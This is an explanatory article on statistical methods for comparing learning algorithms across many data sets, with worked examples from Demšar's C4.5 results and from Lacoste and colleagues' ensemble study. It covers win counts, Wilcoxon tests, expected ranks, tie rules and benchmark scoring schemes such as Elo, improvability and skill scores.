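# Comparing learning methods across many data sets with ranks, win counts and significance tests

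## What a comparison of generic learning methods has to decide

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. A *learning method* is a procedure that turns a set of examples with known answers, the training set, into a *predictor*, a function that gives an answer for a new input. Many methods are generic, meaning that their inventors expect them to work on data as different as loan applications, river levels and tumour records. Inventors usually support that expectation by running the new method and a few rivals on a collection of data sets to see which performs best. Interpreting the results requires first deciding what the comparison is for, and then applying some statistics.

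The first question is whether the comparison is between learning methods or between predictors. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, explained the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one predictor before the instrument ships, so it needs the most accurate predictor it can find. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter ships the learning method instead, because the program has to learn from each user's own flagged messages, and every user ends up with a different predictor.

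Most algorithms have hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of trees or the strength of a penalty. The method being compared also includes the way these are chosen. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, explicitly assumes that each score reflects the whole pipeline, including data handling and tuning.

Comparing learning methods raises two similar questions: which method is better on this data set, and which will be better on a new data set of this kind? A hospital with one archive of scans needs to answer the first, and can test the candidates on its own scans. Someone choosing the default method for a software library needs to answer the second, because the users' data sets are not available for testing. Dietterich listed nine statistical questions in machine learning, eight of them about a single domain. He called the ninth, about new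 domains, perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in the field. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, reduces the list to three comparisons: predictors on one task, methods on one task, and methods across many tasks, which is where claims about generic methods belong.

### What "better" means

A *task* is one prediction problem, which *Sequential Model-Based Ensemble Optimization* (Lacoste, Larochelle and colleagues, 2014) treats as a probability distribution over pairs of an input and its correct answer. A *data set* is a finite sample from that distribution, which researchers split into a training part and a test part, though in everyday use "task" and "data set" are interchangeable. A loss function sets the penalty for a wrong answer, for instance 1 for a misclassified example and 0 for a correct one. A predictor's *true error*,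 or risk, is its expected loss over the whole task, which nobody can observe. The *test error* estimates it as the average loss on the test examples, which are not used in training.

Lacoste, Laviolette and Marchand (2012), in *Bayesian Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms on Single and Multiple Datasets*, gave a formal definition of one method being better than another. It refers to a *context*, the population of tasks to which the claim should apply. Williams offers two examples of a context: the 20 object-recognition problems of an image contest, and a more mixed collection of 54 data sets from the UCI repository, a public archive. In Williams's restatement the definition comes to this:

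q(A, B) = Pr( risk of A(S) < risk of B(S) ), with the task drawn at random from the context and the training set S drawn at random from the task.

Suppose we draw a task, draw a training set from it, train methods A and B on that set, and check which of the two predictors has the lower true error. If we repeated this endlessly, the share of wins for A would be q, the *true winning frequency*. A is better than B in that context when q exceeds one half.

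The definition uses only the order of two errors on the same task, so it works even when errors on different data sets are not on a common scale. However, it ignores the size of a win. Suppose A beats B by a tenth of a percentage point on 60 percent of tasks and loses by ten points on the other 40 percent. A is better by the definition, though B's error rate is nearly four points lower on average. Anyone who would pick B here is interested in the expected difference instead, and has to defend the common scale it requires.

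Other quantities have nearly the same name. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also uses a probability that A outperforms B, but on a single task, across different data splits and random starting weights. A value of 0.9 there means that A wins nine reruns out of ten on that task, which does not imply that A would win on another task. Painsky considers future data sets, but uses the probability that a method beats *all* its competitors at once. This can favor a different method than a pairwise comparison does. In one of Painsky's examples, with three algorithms and five data sets, one algorithm comes first once and second four times, while another comes first twice and third three times. The second algorithm has more outright wins but does worse than the first on three of the five data sets.

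### Two sources of chance

Chance affects a count of wins in two places. The first is within each data set. The test examples are a finite sample, and a different sample could have favoured the other predictor. The training examples are a sample too. Some methods also make random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network, and some recorded answers may be wrong. Dietterich counts these as four sources of variation, and notes that decision trees are especially sensitive to the training sample and can change a great deal when a few examples are added or deleted.

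The other source of uncertainty is the choice of data sets. *Bayesian comparison of learning algorithms for dummies*, the guide to the baycomp software package, gives an example in which A wins on 30 of 50 data sets, so the natural estimate of its winning frequency is 0.6. Another 50 similar data sets might have given 0.55 or, much less likely, 0.2.

Because the claim concerns tasks in general, the sample size is the number of data sets. Demšar (2006) writes in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that it does not depend on the number of examples in each set or the number of training and test runs, and that it can be as small as five and is usually well below 30. Even if every test set were infinite, so that we knew for certain which method won on each of 14 data sets, two equally good methods would still split the wins 9 to 5, or more unevenly, in 42 percent of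 such collections. Only more data sets would reduce this chance variation in the share of wins.

Noise within data sets does less damage. Suppose chance reverses the winner on a fraction e of the data sets, at the same rate whichever method is truly better. If a method's true winning frequency is q, its observed frequency is then q − e(2q − 1). With e at 0.10, a true frequency of 0.70 is observed as 0.66, while 0.50 stays at 0.50. So this noise tends to hide real leads more than it creates false ones, which fits Demšar's advice to get a reliable score on each data set and then leave the score's variance out of the test.

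Leaving out how certain each result is loses information. Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, point out that data sets differ in size and complexity, so some wins are much more certain than others. Dietterich had earlier criticised the sign test, which counts wins, for ignoring this. Lacoste, Laviolette and Marchand designed their Poisson binomial test to correct the problem.

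The items counted in the sample also have to be independent. Williams gives a single-task example with 20,343 test examples, one for each second of video of laboratory mice. Neighbouring seconds look alike and the examples come from only 176 combinations of mouse and video clip, so Williams sets the sample size at 176. Whole data sets can also overlap. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a comparison of automated machine-learning tools, uses 513 data sets, but 67 data-set names appear more than once because the source archive gives different versions of the same data separate identifiers, so the effective sample is somewhat smaller than 513.

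A related weakness, which is harder to repair, is that researchers seldom draw data sets at random from a well-defined population and instead take what public archives hold. *Winning by Peeking* at least specifies that its data sets have between 50 and 100,000 rows, at most 500 columns and under 30 percent missing values. A win there is decent evidence about ordinary tables of that size. For anything else, readers have to judge how closely the new problem resembles the ones tested.

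### Tests and posteriors, with a coin

Each data set can be treated as a coin flip that lands heads if method A wins and tails if method B wins. The question is then whether the coin favours heads. For example, 8 wins for A on 10 data sets would be 8 heads in 10 flips.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is nothing to find, which here means that the coin is fair. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. With a fair coin, all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses are equally likely, and 56 of them have 8 or more heads, so p is 0.055.

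That p-value is *one-sided*, because it counts only a surplus of heads. A *two-sided* p-value also counts 8 or more tails, which doubles it to 0.109. The one-sided version is fair only if the researcher decided before the first flip that a surplus of tails would not count as a finding. Both versions appear in published comparisons. Demšar tabulates two-sided critical values, whereas *Agnostic Bayesian Learning of Ensembles* (Lacoste, Larochelle and colleagues, 2014) highlights results with a one-sided p-value below 0.1, equivalent to a two-sided p-value below 0.2.

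A *false positive* is a verdict of "biased" on a fair coin. A researcher who calls a coin biased whenever ten flips show nine or more of the same face will make this mistake with 2.1 percent of fair coins. *Power* is the chance of detecting a real bias. Under the same rule, the researcher has only a 15 percent chance of detecting a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. For the same reason, a non-significant result on ten data sets is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

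The Bayesian approach starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what one believes before seeing the data. For a coin, a flat prior treats every possible bias as equally likely. Bayes' rule updates the prior with the data to give the *posterior* distribution. With the flat prior, 8 heads in 10 flips give a posterior probability of 0.97 that the coin favours heads. With a prior equivalent to about a hundred earlier flips split evenly between heads and tails, the same data give 0.72. The posterior probability that method A is better than method B, written Pr(A ≻ B), also depends on the prior.

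A p-value is the probability of data given a hypothesis, not the probability of the hypothesis given the data, which also depends on a prior. Suppose a bag holds 99 fair coins and one that lands heads 80 percent of the time, and a coin drawn at random lands heads 8 times in ten flips. The p-value is 0.055, as before, but the probability that the coin is fair is 0.94, because almost all the coins in the bag are fair. Likewise, a p-value of 0.05 in a comparison of two methods does not mean a 5 percent chance that they are equal, or a 95 percent chance that one is better.

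The confusion may persist because the numbers sometimes agree. Corani and Benavoli show that, for a t-test on repeated splits of a single data set, one particular prior makes the posterior probability of a positive difference exactly one minus the p-value. The meanings still differ, and with another prior the numbers differ too.

### What researchers have done in practice

Demšar reviewed the 1999 to 2003 papers of the International Conference on Machine Learning and found 174 that compared at least two predictors or methods. Depending on the year, between 26 and 53 percent of these used some procedure for an overall comparison. The procedures were mostly t-tests on pairs of methods, which check whether the average difference in score is distinguishable from zero, and counts of wins and losses. These percentages overstate the use of statistical tests because they include papers that only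 averaged scores or counted wins and losses.

Later surveys differ in how often they found significance tests. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers 71 studies of a technique that generates synthetic examples of a rare class. The share with no significance test fell from 64 percent before 2010 to 17 percent since 2021. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found p-value tests in 46 of 101 studies. In medical imaging, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found them in only 13 percent of classification papers and 10 percent of segmentation papers at a leading 2023 conference, although more than 80 percent of the papers claimed that their method outperformed its rivals. These surveys count different things, so they can't be combined to show a trend, and the tests they counted may not have suited the questions being studied.

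Two published sets of results are small enough to check by hand. Demšar used 14 data sets to compare C4.5, a well-known program for learning decision trees, with three variants that tune one or both of two settings. In *Sequential Model-Based Ensemble Optimization*, Lacoste and colleagues compared four ways of getting a final predictor from an algorithm with hyperparameters. Two keep the single best configuration, and two combine many configurations into an ensemble. The comparison covered 22 regression data sets, where the answer is a number, and 39 classification data sets, where it is a category.

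## Why raw scores are not averaged across data sets

Lacoste and colleagues reported average ranks and shares of wins instead of averaging each method's scores across data sets. Their four methods are meant to work on very different tasks, so they wanted measures that do not assume *commensurability*, which means that scores from different data sets lie on a common scale and can meaningfully be added. They cited Demšar for this reasoning.

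### A change of units

Regression makes the problem easy to see. Suppose methods A and B predict river levels, house prices and delivery times, with these (invented) typical errors on the test examples:

| Data set | Error of A | Error of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| River level, cm | 12 | 15 | A |
| House price, thousand dollars | 20 | 22 | A |
| Delivery time, hours | 0.5 | 0.3 | B |
| **Mean, delivery time in hours** | 10.8 | 12.4 | A |
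| Delivery time, minutes | 30 | 18 | B |
| **Mean, delivery time in minutes** | 20.7 | 18.3 | B |

A has the lower mean error if delivery times are in hours, but B does if they are in minutes. The predictions and ranks are the same in both cases, with A first on rivers and houses and second on deliveries. The means add centimetres to dollars, so 10.8 and 20.7 have no clear unit.

In classification the problem is harder to spot, because every error rate is a percentage. Webb wrote in 2000 that it is "debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable". Demšar quotes this and adds that if the results are not comparable, their averages are meaningless. If 1 percent of the transactions in a data set are fraudulent, a predictor that never flags anything has an error rate of 1 percent, so getting down to 0.5 percent is an achievement. On a task where the best methods all have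 error rates around 30 percent, a half-point improvement may be negligible. An average of error rates gives both improvements the same weight.

Averages are also sensitive to outliers. One excellent result can make up for poor results everywhere else, and one total failure can outweigh fair results on most data sets. Demšar accepts that someone may want this, but thinks people generally prefer methods that do well on as many problems as possible. This is a judgement about users and won't hold for all of them. Demšar also argues that, since few papers reported averages, the field must find them meaningless. This was weak evidence in 2006 and is out of date now, since many current benchmarks publish averages of rescaled scores.

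### The paired t-test

The same objections apply to the paired t-test, which was the usual significance test in the papers Demšar reviewed. The researcher takes the difference between the two methods' scores on each of N data sets and computes

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √N).

In a paired t-test, a t far from zero counts as significant. The numerator of t is the mean of the differences between the two methods' scores. This equals the difference between their mean scores, so a change of units that distorts the averages also distorts the numerator. Pairing the scores improves only the denominator, by removing the variation between easy and hard data sets.

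A very large win on one data set can make a paired t-test *less* likely to detect that a method is better, because it raises the standard deviation of the differences as well as their mean.

The t-test also requires the differences to follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), unless there are about 30 data sets or more. There is no reason to expect a normal distribution across a collection of prediction problems. Tests for normality, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, seldom detect a departure from it in a small sample, so a researcher with 14 data sets needs the assumption but can't reliably check it.

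### What each summary assumes

Several options lie between averaging raw scores and counting wins, and they differ in what must be comparable across data sets. The table applies six of them to the invented example. The fourth needs a baseline, which here is always predicting the average, with assumed errors of 20 cm, 30 thousand dollars and 1 hour.

| Summary | What has to mean the same on every data set | Leader, hours | Leader, minutes |
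|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | One unit of error | A | B |
| Mean relative difference | A given percentage gap | B | B |
| Geometric mean of error ratios | A given ratio | B | B |
| Mean score rescaled between the baseline and the best method | A given share of the distance between them | A | A |
| Signed ranks of differences | Which of two differences is larger | A | Level |
| Wins | Nothing | A | A |

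A *relative difference* divides the gap between two scores by their average, so the unit cancels out. Demšar mentions it as a simple way to compensate for data sets of different difficulty. However, the result depends on whether the scores are accuracies or errors. Going from 98 to 99 percent accuracy is a relative difference of 1 percent in accuracy but 67 percent in error.

The *geometric mean* of N ratios is the Nth root of their product. A's error is 0.8 times B's on rivers, 0.91 times on houses and 1.67 times on deliveries. The product of these ratios is 1.21 and its cube root is 1.066, so by this measure A's errors are 6.6 percent larger than B's. The ordinary mean is a poor choice for ratios. If A's error is half of B's on one data set and double on another, the mean ratio is 1.25 whether A's error is divided by B's or B's by A's, so each method looks 25 percent worse than the other.

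Webb used geometric means of ratios. Demšar questioned their usefulness because they amount to averaging the logarithms of the scores. He is right that they do, and taking logarithms doesn't make a hard task comparable to an easy one. But the ratios do remove units, which matters a great deal in regression. Demšar's examples were accuracy and AUC, which have no units.

A *rescaled score* gives the baseline 0 and the best method 1, so the choice of baseline can change which method has the highest average. In the example, A averages 0.90 and B averages 0.81. If the baseline's error on delivery times were 0.6 hours instead of 1 hour, A would drop to 0.78 and B would lead.

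The table does not list the summaries strictly from strong assumptions to weak ones. Signed ranks require less than a mean of differences, but they still compare a difference on one data set with a difference on another, so the unit matters. B's lead on deliveries is the smallest of the three differences when measured in hours and the largest when measured in minutes. The win count is the only summary here that does not require anything to be comparable between data sets.

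### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Demšar recommends a test based on signed ranks for comparing two methods. Unlike a count of wins, it makes some use of the size of the differences in score, so it is usually more likely to detect a real difference between the methods.

Demšar's example uses two of the four C4.5 versions. One sets m, the minimum number of examples in a leaf of the tree, to zero. The other tunes m, choosing from nine values between 0 and 50 by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on one part of the training examples and checking on the rest. The score is AUC, the probability that the predictor rates a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect predictor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. These are the results, ordered by the size of the difference:

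| Data set | m = 0 | m tuned | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 | 5 |
| liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 | 6 |
| breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 | 7 |
| voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 | 8 |
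| breast cancer wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 | 9 |
| wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 | 10 |
| primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 | 11 |
| cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 | 12 |
| rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 | 13 |
| lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 | 14 |

The test has four steps:

1. Subtract one method's score from the other's on each data set.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest. Equal differences share the average of their ranks, which is why adult and iris both get 3.5.
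3. Add up the ranks of the data sets where the second method won, and separately the ranks of those where it lost. Split the ranks of zero differences evenly between the two sums. (If the number of zeros is odd, drop one.)
4. Compare the smaller sum with the critical value for that number of data sets.

The tuned version lost on breast cancer and iris, which have ranks 7 and 3.5. Adding 1.5, half the ranks of the two ties, gives a losing sum of 12. The winning sum is 93, and the two sums add up to 105, as they should for 14 data sets (14 × 15 / 2). The critical value for 14 data sets at a two-sided threshold of 0.05 is 21. Since 12 is below 21, Demšar rejects the hypothesis that the two versions perform equally well.

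The critical value of 21 comes from counting the possible combinations of signs. If the methods were equivalent, the signs of the differences would be like 14 fair coin flips, with 16,384 equally likely outcomes. With the ranks 1 to 14 and no ties, 405 of these outcomes, or 2.5 percent, give a losing sum of 21 or less. Another 2.5 percent favor the other method as strongly. Only 70 outcomes give a losing sum of 12 or less, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.009.

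For larger collections there is a normal approximation. With T as the smaller sum,

z = (T − N(N+1)/4) / √(N(N+1)(2N+1)/24),

and the result is significant at 0.05 if z is below −1.96. Here z is −2.54.

The t-test also finds a significant difference on these data, with t = 2.85 against a critical value of 2.16. But if the tuned version had scored a perfect 1.000 on lymphography instead of 0.838, t would fall to 1.72, which is not significant, because the larger difference would increase the standard deviation. The Wilcoxon result would not change, since lymphography already has the highest rank.

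Distribution-free tests of this kind relax the assumptions about the distribution but don't remove all of them, according to *Lesson 20* of a Penn State statistics course. The coin-flip argument needs the differences to be symmetric around zero when the methods are equivalent, so it fails for a method that typically wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot, even if its wins and losses balance out on average. Demšar advises against rounding the differences to one or two decimals, since this creates ties and makes the test weaker.

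The test also assumes that differences on different data sets are commensurable, but "only qualitatively", in Demšar's words. A larger difference counts for more, but how much larger doesn't matter. The test therefore treats an AUC gain of 0.063 on lymphography as bigger than a gain of 0.021 on wine. Measured by the share of remaining error removed, the gain on lymphography is smaller, because tuning removed 28 percent of the error there and about half on wine (from 0.043 to 0.022). Ranking the data sets by the ratio of the errors changes the order a lot, but it gives rank sums of 93.5 and 11.5, counting mushroom, where both errors are zero, as a tie. In this case the conclusion does not depend on the scale. This check takes a few minutes and is worth doing whenever the test is used on scores from unrelated problems.

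### When an average is the right summary

Demšar accepts averaging across related problems, such as patient records for one disease from several hospitals, or several text-mining tasks with similar properties. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for computer-vision models, similarly averages a model's score on a given metric over the data sets for each type of task. It then uses ranks to combine different metrics and tasks, because overlap between image regions and error in pixel values have no common scale, and because ranks stop any one data set or metric from dominating the result.

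The person using the results can also provide a common scale. If a retailer forecasts demand in 40 shops and can put a dollar cost on each error, the method with the lowest average cost is the right choice, even if it loses in 25 of the shops, because the retailer pays the total cost.

Someone who has to avoid rare, large failures needs to look at the individual differences, particularly the worst ones. In the Wilcoxon test on 14 data sets, the largest difference contributes 14 of the 105 rank points whether it is 0.063 or 0.4. This makes the test robust, but a disastrous loss then counts for hardly more than the second-largest one. A count of wins ignores the size of the losses entirely.

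### How current benchmarks rescale scores

Recent benchmarks often publish two summaries, one based on wins or ranks and one that keeps some information about the size of the differences. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 models on 51 tabular data sets. It measures errors on three scales, one each for two-class problems, problems with more classes, and regression. Its main measure is Elo, the chess rating system, which uses only wins and losses. A gap of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of ten to one.

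They also introduced *improvability*, which is how much lower the best method's error is, as a percentage of the error of the method in question:

improvability = (error − best error) / error × 100%.

In the invented example, A's improvability is 0 percent on rivers and houses and 40 percent on deliveries, an average of 13.3 percent. B's is 20, 9.1 and 0 percent on the same data sets, an average of 9.7 percent. Lower is better, so B leads. Improvability is always between 0 and 100 percent, which limits the effect of an outlier. With 51 data sets, one very bad result can raise the average by at most 2 points. That can still change the order, because the top entries were close together.

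LightGBM and CatBoost are both programs that build a sequence of decision trees. On the launch leaderboard, the tuned and ensembled version of LightGBM had a higher Elo than that of CatBoost, 1532 to 1489. CatBoost did better on improvability, where lower is better, with 7.6 percent to LightGBM's 8.3. This would happen if LightGBM won more often but lost by larger margins. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a report on a newer model for tables, gives both measures and calls them complementary.

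Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, used a different kind of rescaling for 100 forecasting tasks. They don't rely on win rates alone because a win rate ignores the size of the differences and changes when someone adds a new model to the benchmark. They also report a *skill score*. To compute it, they divide a model's error on each task by the error of a fixed simple forecast, take the geometric mean of these ratios, and subtract it from 1. A score of 0 means the model is no better than the simple forecast on average, and 1 means it is perfect. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 to reduce the influence of extreme values.

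Shchur and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it is less sensitive to outliers, opposite ratios such as ½ and 2 cancel out, and the ranking of the models does not depend on the baseline. On each task, log(A's error / baseline error) − log(B's error / baseline error) equals log(A's error / B's error), so the baseline drops out of the comparison as long as no ratio hits the limits. With scores rescaled between a baseline and the best method, the ranking can depend on the baseline, as the delivery times showed.

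*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same skill score and limits for its own forecasting tasks. The report on the forecasting model *t0* (2026) shows why it helps to have both a skill score and a win rate. On all 100 tasks of fev-bench, one version of the model had a skill score of 42.2 percent and a win rate of 59.6 percent. On the 42 tasks that come with useful side information, such as weather data, it beat its rivals more often, with a win rate of 62.8 percent, but improved less on the simple forecast, with a skill score of 39.7 percent.

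Other benchmarks scale each score relative to the models being compared. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, gives the best model 1 and the worst 0 in each competition, because the raw metrics differ in scale and direction. With this method, one terrible model pushes the other models' scores close together. For example, errors of 10, 11 and 12 become scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, but adding a model with an error of 100 changes those scores to 1, 0.99 and 0.98. One of the TabArena measures reduces this problem by giving 0 to the median model instead of the worst and raising negative scores to 0.

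The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scale set by two fixed reference models, the weaker at 0 and the stronger at 1. Scores outside this range are not clipped, so a very bad result can still pull down the average. Its aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

The choice of summary often makes little difference to the overall order. *ScoringBench* (2026) ranked models for tabular data by average rank and by average standardised score, which measures how many standard deviations a model is from the mean of all the models on a data set. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.97. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Aggregation* that Elo, average rank and win rate put the 27 models then on the TabArena leaderboard in nearly the same order, and that improvability largely agreed. Even when two rankings are highly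 correlated, neighbouring models can swap places, as LightGBM and CatBoost did.

These measures can also miss things a user might want, even though they agree. Tschalzev and colleagues added an imaginary model to the leaderboard that came sixth on every data set, and it took first place on both Elo and average rank. Another imaginary model came first on more than half of the data sets and last on the rest. It ranked outside the top ten on four of the five measures, but someone with time to try several methods on their own data would much rather include it than the first model.

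## Computing expected rank and pairwise winning frequency

Counting wins needs no common scale between data sets, and Lacoste and colleagues built both of their summaries on it. Take K methods and L data sets, and write R_j(i) for the test error of method i on data set j. I[...] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The rank of method i on data set j is the number of methods that did at least as well as i, including i itself:

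rank of i on j = Σ_l I[ R_j(l) ≤ R_j(i) ], with l running over all K methods.

The best method gets 1 and the worst gets K. The expected rank is the average over the data sets:

E[Rank]_i = (1/L) Σ_j (rank of i on j).

The winning frequency of method i against method l is the share of data sets on which i has the lower error:

ρ(i, l) = (1/L) Σ_j I[ R_j(i) < R_j(l) ].

A good method has a low expected rank and high winning frequencies. When ρ(i, l) is above 0.5, Lacoste and colleagues call method i better than method l, subject to a test of whether chance could explain the lead. ρ estimates q, the true winning frequency over the whole population of tasks.

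### Ties

Taken literally, the formulas penalize ties. Two methods that share first place both get rank 2, because each did at least as well as the other, and neither gets a win. On mushroom, one of Demšar's 14 data sets, all four versions of C4.5 reach a perfect AUC of 1.000, so the rank formula would put all four in last place.

Lacoste and colleagues avoid this in a footnote by giving each tied method half a win. The matching rule for ranks, which Demšar uses, gives tied methods the average of the places they share. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, write a method's rank as 1, plus the number of methods that did better, plus half the number that tied with it. On mushroom, every method gets 1 + 0 + 3/2 = 2.5.

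With this rule, the two winning frequencies of a pair add up to 1, and the expected ranks of K methods add up to K(K + 1)/2. These sums can be used to check a published table. In *Agnostic Bayesian Learning of Ensembles*, Lacoste and colleagues print the "at least as good" formula, but the expected ranks in their first comparison of four methods are 2.43, 2.43, 2.46 and 2.67. These add up to 9.99, which matches the 10 expected for averaged ranks up to rounding. Unless there were no ties, they must have averaged the ranks there too.

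The choice of rule can affect which method ranks best. These are the expected ranks of Demšar's four methods under three rules. The tuned parameters are m and, in two of the versions, cf, a confidence setting that controls how heavily C4.5 prunes its trees.

| Method | Ties get the worse place | Ties share the average | Ties get the better place |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, default settings | 3.286 | 3.143 | 3.000 |
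| C4.5+m (m tuned) | 2.214 | 2.000 | 1.786 |
| C4.5+cf (cf tuned) | 3.000 | 2.893 | 2.786 |
| C4.5+m+cf (both tuned) | 2.143 | 1.964 | 1.786 |

The top two methods are equal under the last rule, which is common in sport. C4.5+m gains more from this rule because it has more ties.

Rounding can also create ties. On the voting data set, Demšar's table shows an AUC of 0.975 for both C4.5+cf and C4.5+m+cf but ranks them second and third, presumably because they differ in a later decimal place. Anyone who recomputes the ranks from the printed scores will get an average rank of 1.929 for C4.5+m+cf instead of 1.964. Ranking the unrounded scores is better.

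### How the two measures are related

With averaged ranks, a method's rank on one data set is 1 plus its number of losses there, where a tie counts as half a loss. Averaging over the data sets turns the losses to each rival into a losing frequency, so

E[Rank]_i = 1 + Σ_{l≠i} ρ(l, i) = K − Σ_{l≠i} ρ(i, l).

A method's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of its losing frequencies against each of its rivals. Lacoste and colleagues give the formula for two methods, E[Rank]_i = 1 + (1 − ρ(i, l)), where expected rank and winning frequency contain the same information. The general formula requires ranks and winning frequencies to treat ties the same way. It fails if a tie counts as half a win but tied methods all get the worse rank.

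Here are the wins of Demšar's methods in each pairing, out of 14 data sets:

| Wins of the row against the column | C4.5 | C4.5+m | C4.5+cf | C4.5+m+cf | All wins (of 42) | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | – | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 12 | 3.143 |
| C4.5+m | 11 | – | 10.5 | 6.5 | 28 | 2.000 |
| C4.5+cf | 7.5 | 3.5 | – | 4.5 | 15.5 | 2.893 |
| C4.5+m+cf | 11.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | – | 28.5 | 1.964 |

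Over the 14 data sets, C4.5+m+cf has 11.5, 7.5 and 9.5 wins against its three rivals, so it has 2.5, 6.5 and 4.5 losses. The losses total 13.5, which gives an average rank of 1 + 13.5/14 = 1.964, the value Demšar reports. The other three rows work the same way.

In the win table, C4.5+m+cf leads C4.5+m by half a win out of 42, so the difference between their expected ranks, 1.964 and 2.000, is about as small as it could be. Tuning cf alone won 7.5 times out of 14 against the default settings, which is hardly any improvement, while tuning m alone won 11.

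Two other common summaries are the expected rank in another form. The *average win rate* is a method's average winning frequency against its K − 1 rivals, which equals (K − E[Rank]) / (K − 1). For C4.5+m+cf this is 28.5/42, or 0.68. The *Borda count*, from voting theory, gives K − 1 points for first place, K − 2 for second and so on down to 0. A method's points on a data set are the number of rivals it beat there, so its Borda count is its total number of wins. If every method has a result on every data set, all three summaries put the methods in the same order.

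### Adding methods can reverse the order

The identity also shows a weakness of expected rank. Expected rank is a sum over every method in the pool, so it can change when someone adds or removes another method, whereas a winning frequency depends only on the two methods compared.

Suppose A beats B on 6 of 10 data sets. With only these two in the pool, A's expected rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Now add C and D, with these results:

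| Number of data sets | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |

A's expected rank is now (6 × 1 + 4 × 4)/10 = 2.2, and B's is still (6 × 2 + 4 × 1)/10 = 1.6. B now has the better expected rank, although the results of A and B haven't changed and A still beats B on 60 percent of the data sets.

Subtracting one expected rank from the other shows where the change comes from:

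E[Rank]_A − E[Rank]_B = (1 − 2ρ(A, B)) + Σ_m [ ρ(B, m) − ρ(A, m) ],

where m runs over the other methods in the pool. The first term is the direct comparison, here −0.2 in A's favour. Each added method then helps whichever of the two beats it more often. B beats C and D every time and A beats them 60 percent of the time, so each adds 0.4 in B's favour, and the total is 0.6. One added method would have been enough to reverse the order.

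This can be reasonable, because B never finishes below second and so is the safer choice for someone whose alternative could be any of the other three methods. But someone choosing only between A and B should look at their winning frequency, because C and D are irrelevant to that choice.

The 2014 results on ensembles include a reversal of this kind. Lacoste and colleagues gave each of their four methods 150 hyperparameter configurations to try. The two that keep a single configuration are RS, or random search, which picks configurations at random, and SMBO, sequential model-based optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. ERS and ESMBO are their ensemble versions. For gradient-boosted trees on the 22 regression data sets, the winning frequencies were:

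| Row against column | ERS | ESMBO | RS | SMBO | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS | – | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| ESMBO | 0.48 | – | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.85 |
| RS | 0.23 | 0.23 | – | 0.42 | 3.12 |
| SMBO | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.58 | – | 3.19 |

SMBO beat RS on 58 percent of the data sets but has the worse expected rank, because RS beat the two ensembles more often. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that RS was slightly better than SMBO. Both measures support the paper's main conclusion that the ensembles beat the single models.

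Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found that changing the pool of compared methods could reverse the order of two well-known methods for classifying time series (sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats). They used published accuracies on 108 data sets. InceptionTime, a neural network, had a better average rank than DrCIF, a method based on intervals of the series, when the pool included ResNet, a neural network weaker than InceptionTime. When they replaced ResNet with STSF, an interval method weaker than DrCIF, DrCIF ranked better. A method tends to gain when the pool includes a weaker method of the same kind, because it beats the weaker method on most data sets, while an unrelated rival loses to the weaker method more often.

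They also showed that this could be done on purpose. They simulated weakened versions of DrCIF and another method, TS-CHIEF, by mixing each method's accuracies with those of a poor method. Swapping one weakened version for the other reversed the order of the two originals. A researcher who compares a new method with three earlier versions of it and one outside method may get the same benefit without intending to.

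Their published win counts make it possible to follow a smaller case step by step. ROCKET had higher accuracy than H-InceptionTime, a variant of InceptionTime, on 51 data sets and lower accuracy on 49, with 8 ties. With the identity, their expected ranks in growing pools are:

| Pool | ROCKET | H-InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|
| The two alone | 1.491 | 1.509 |
| Add MultiROCKET | 2.120 | 2.120 |
| Add InceptionTime | 2.551 | 2.551 |
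| Add ResNet | 2.880 | 2.856 |

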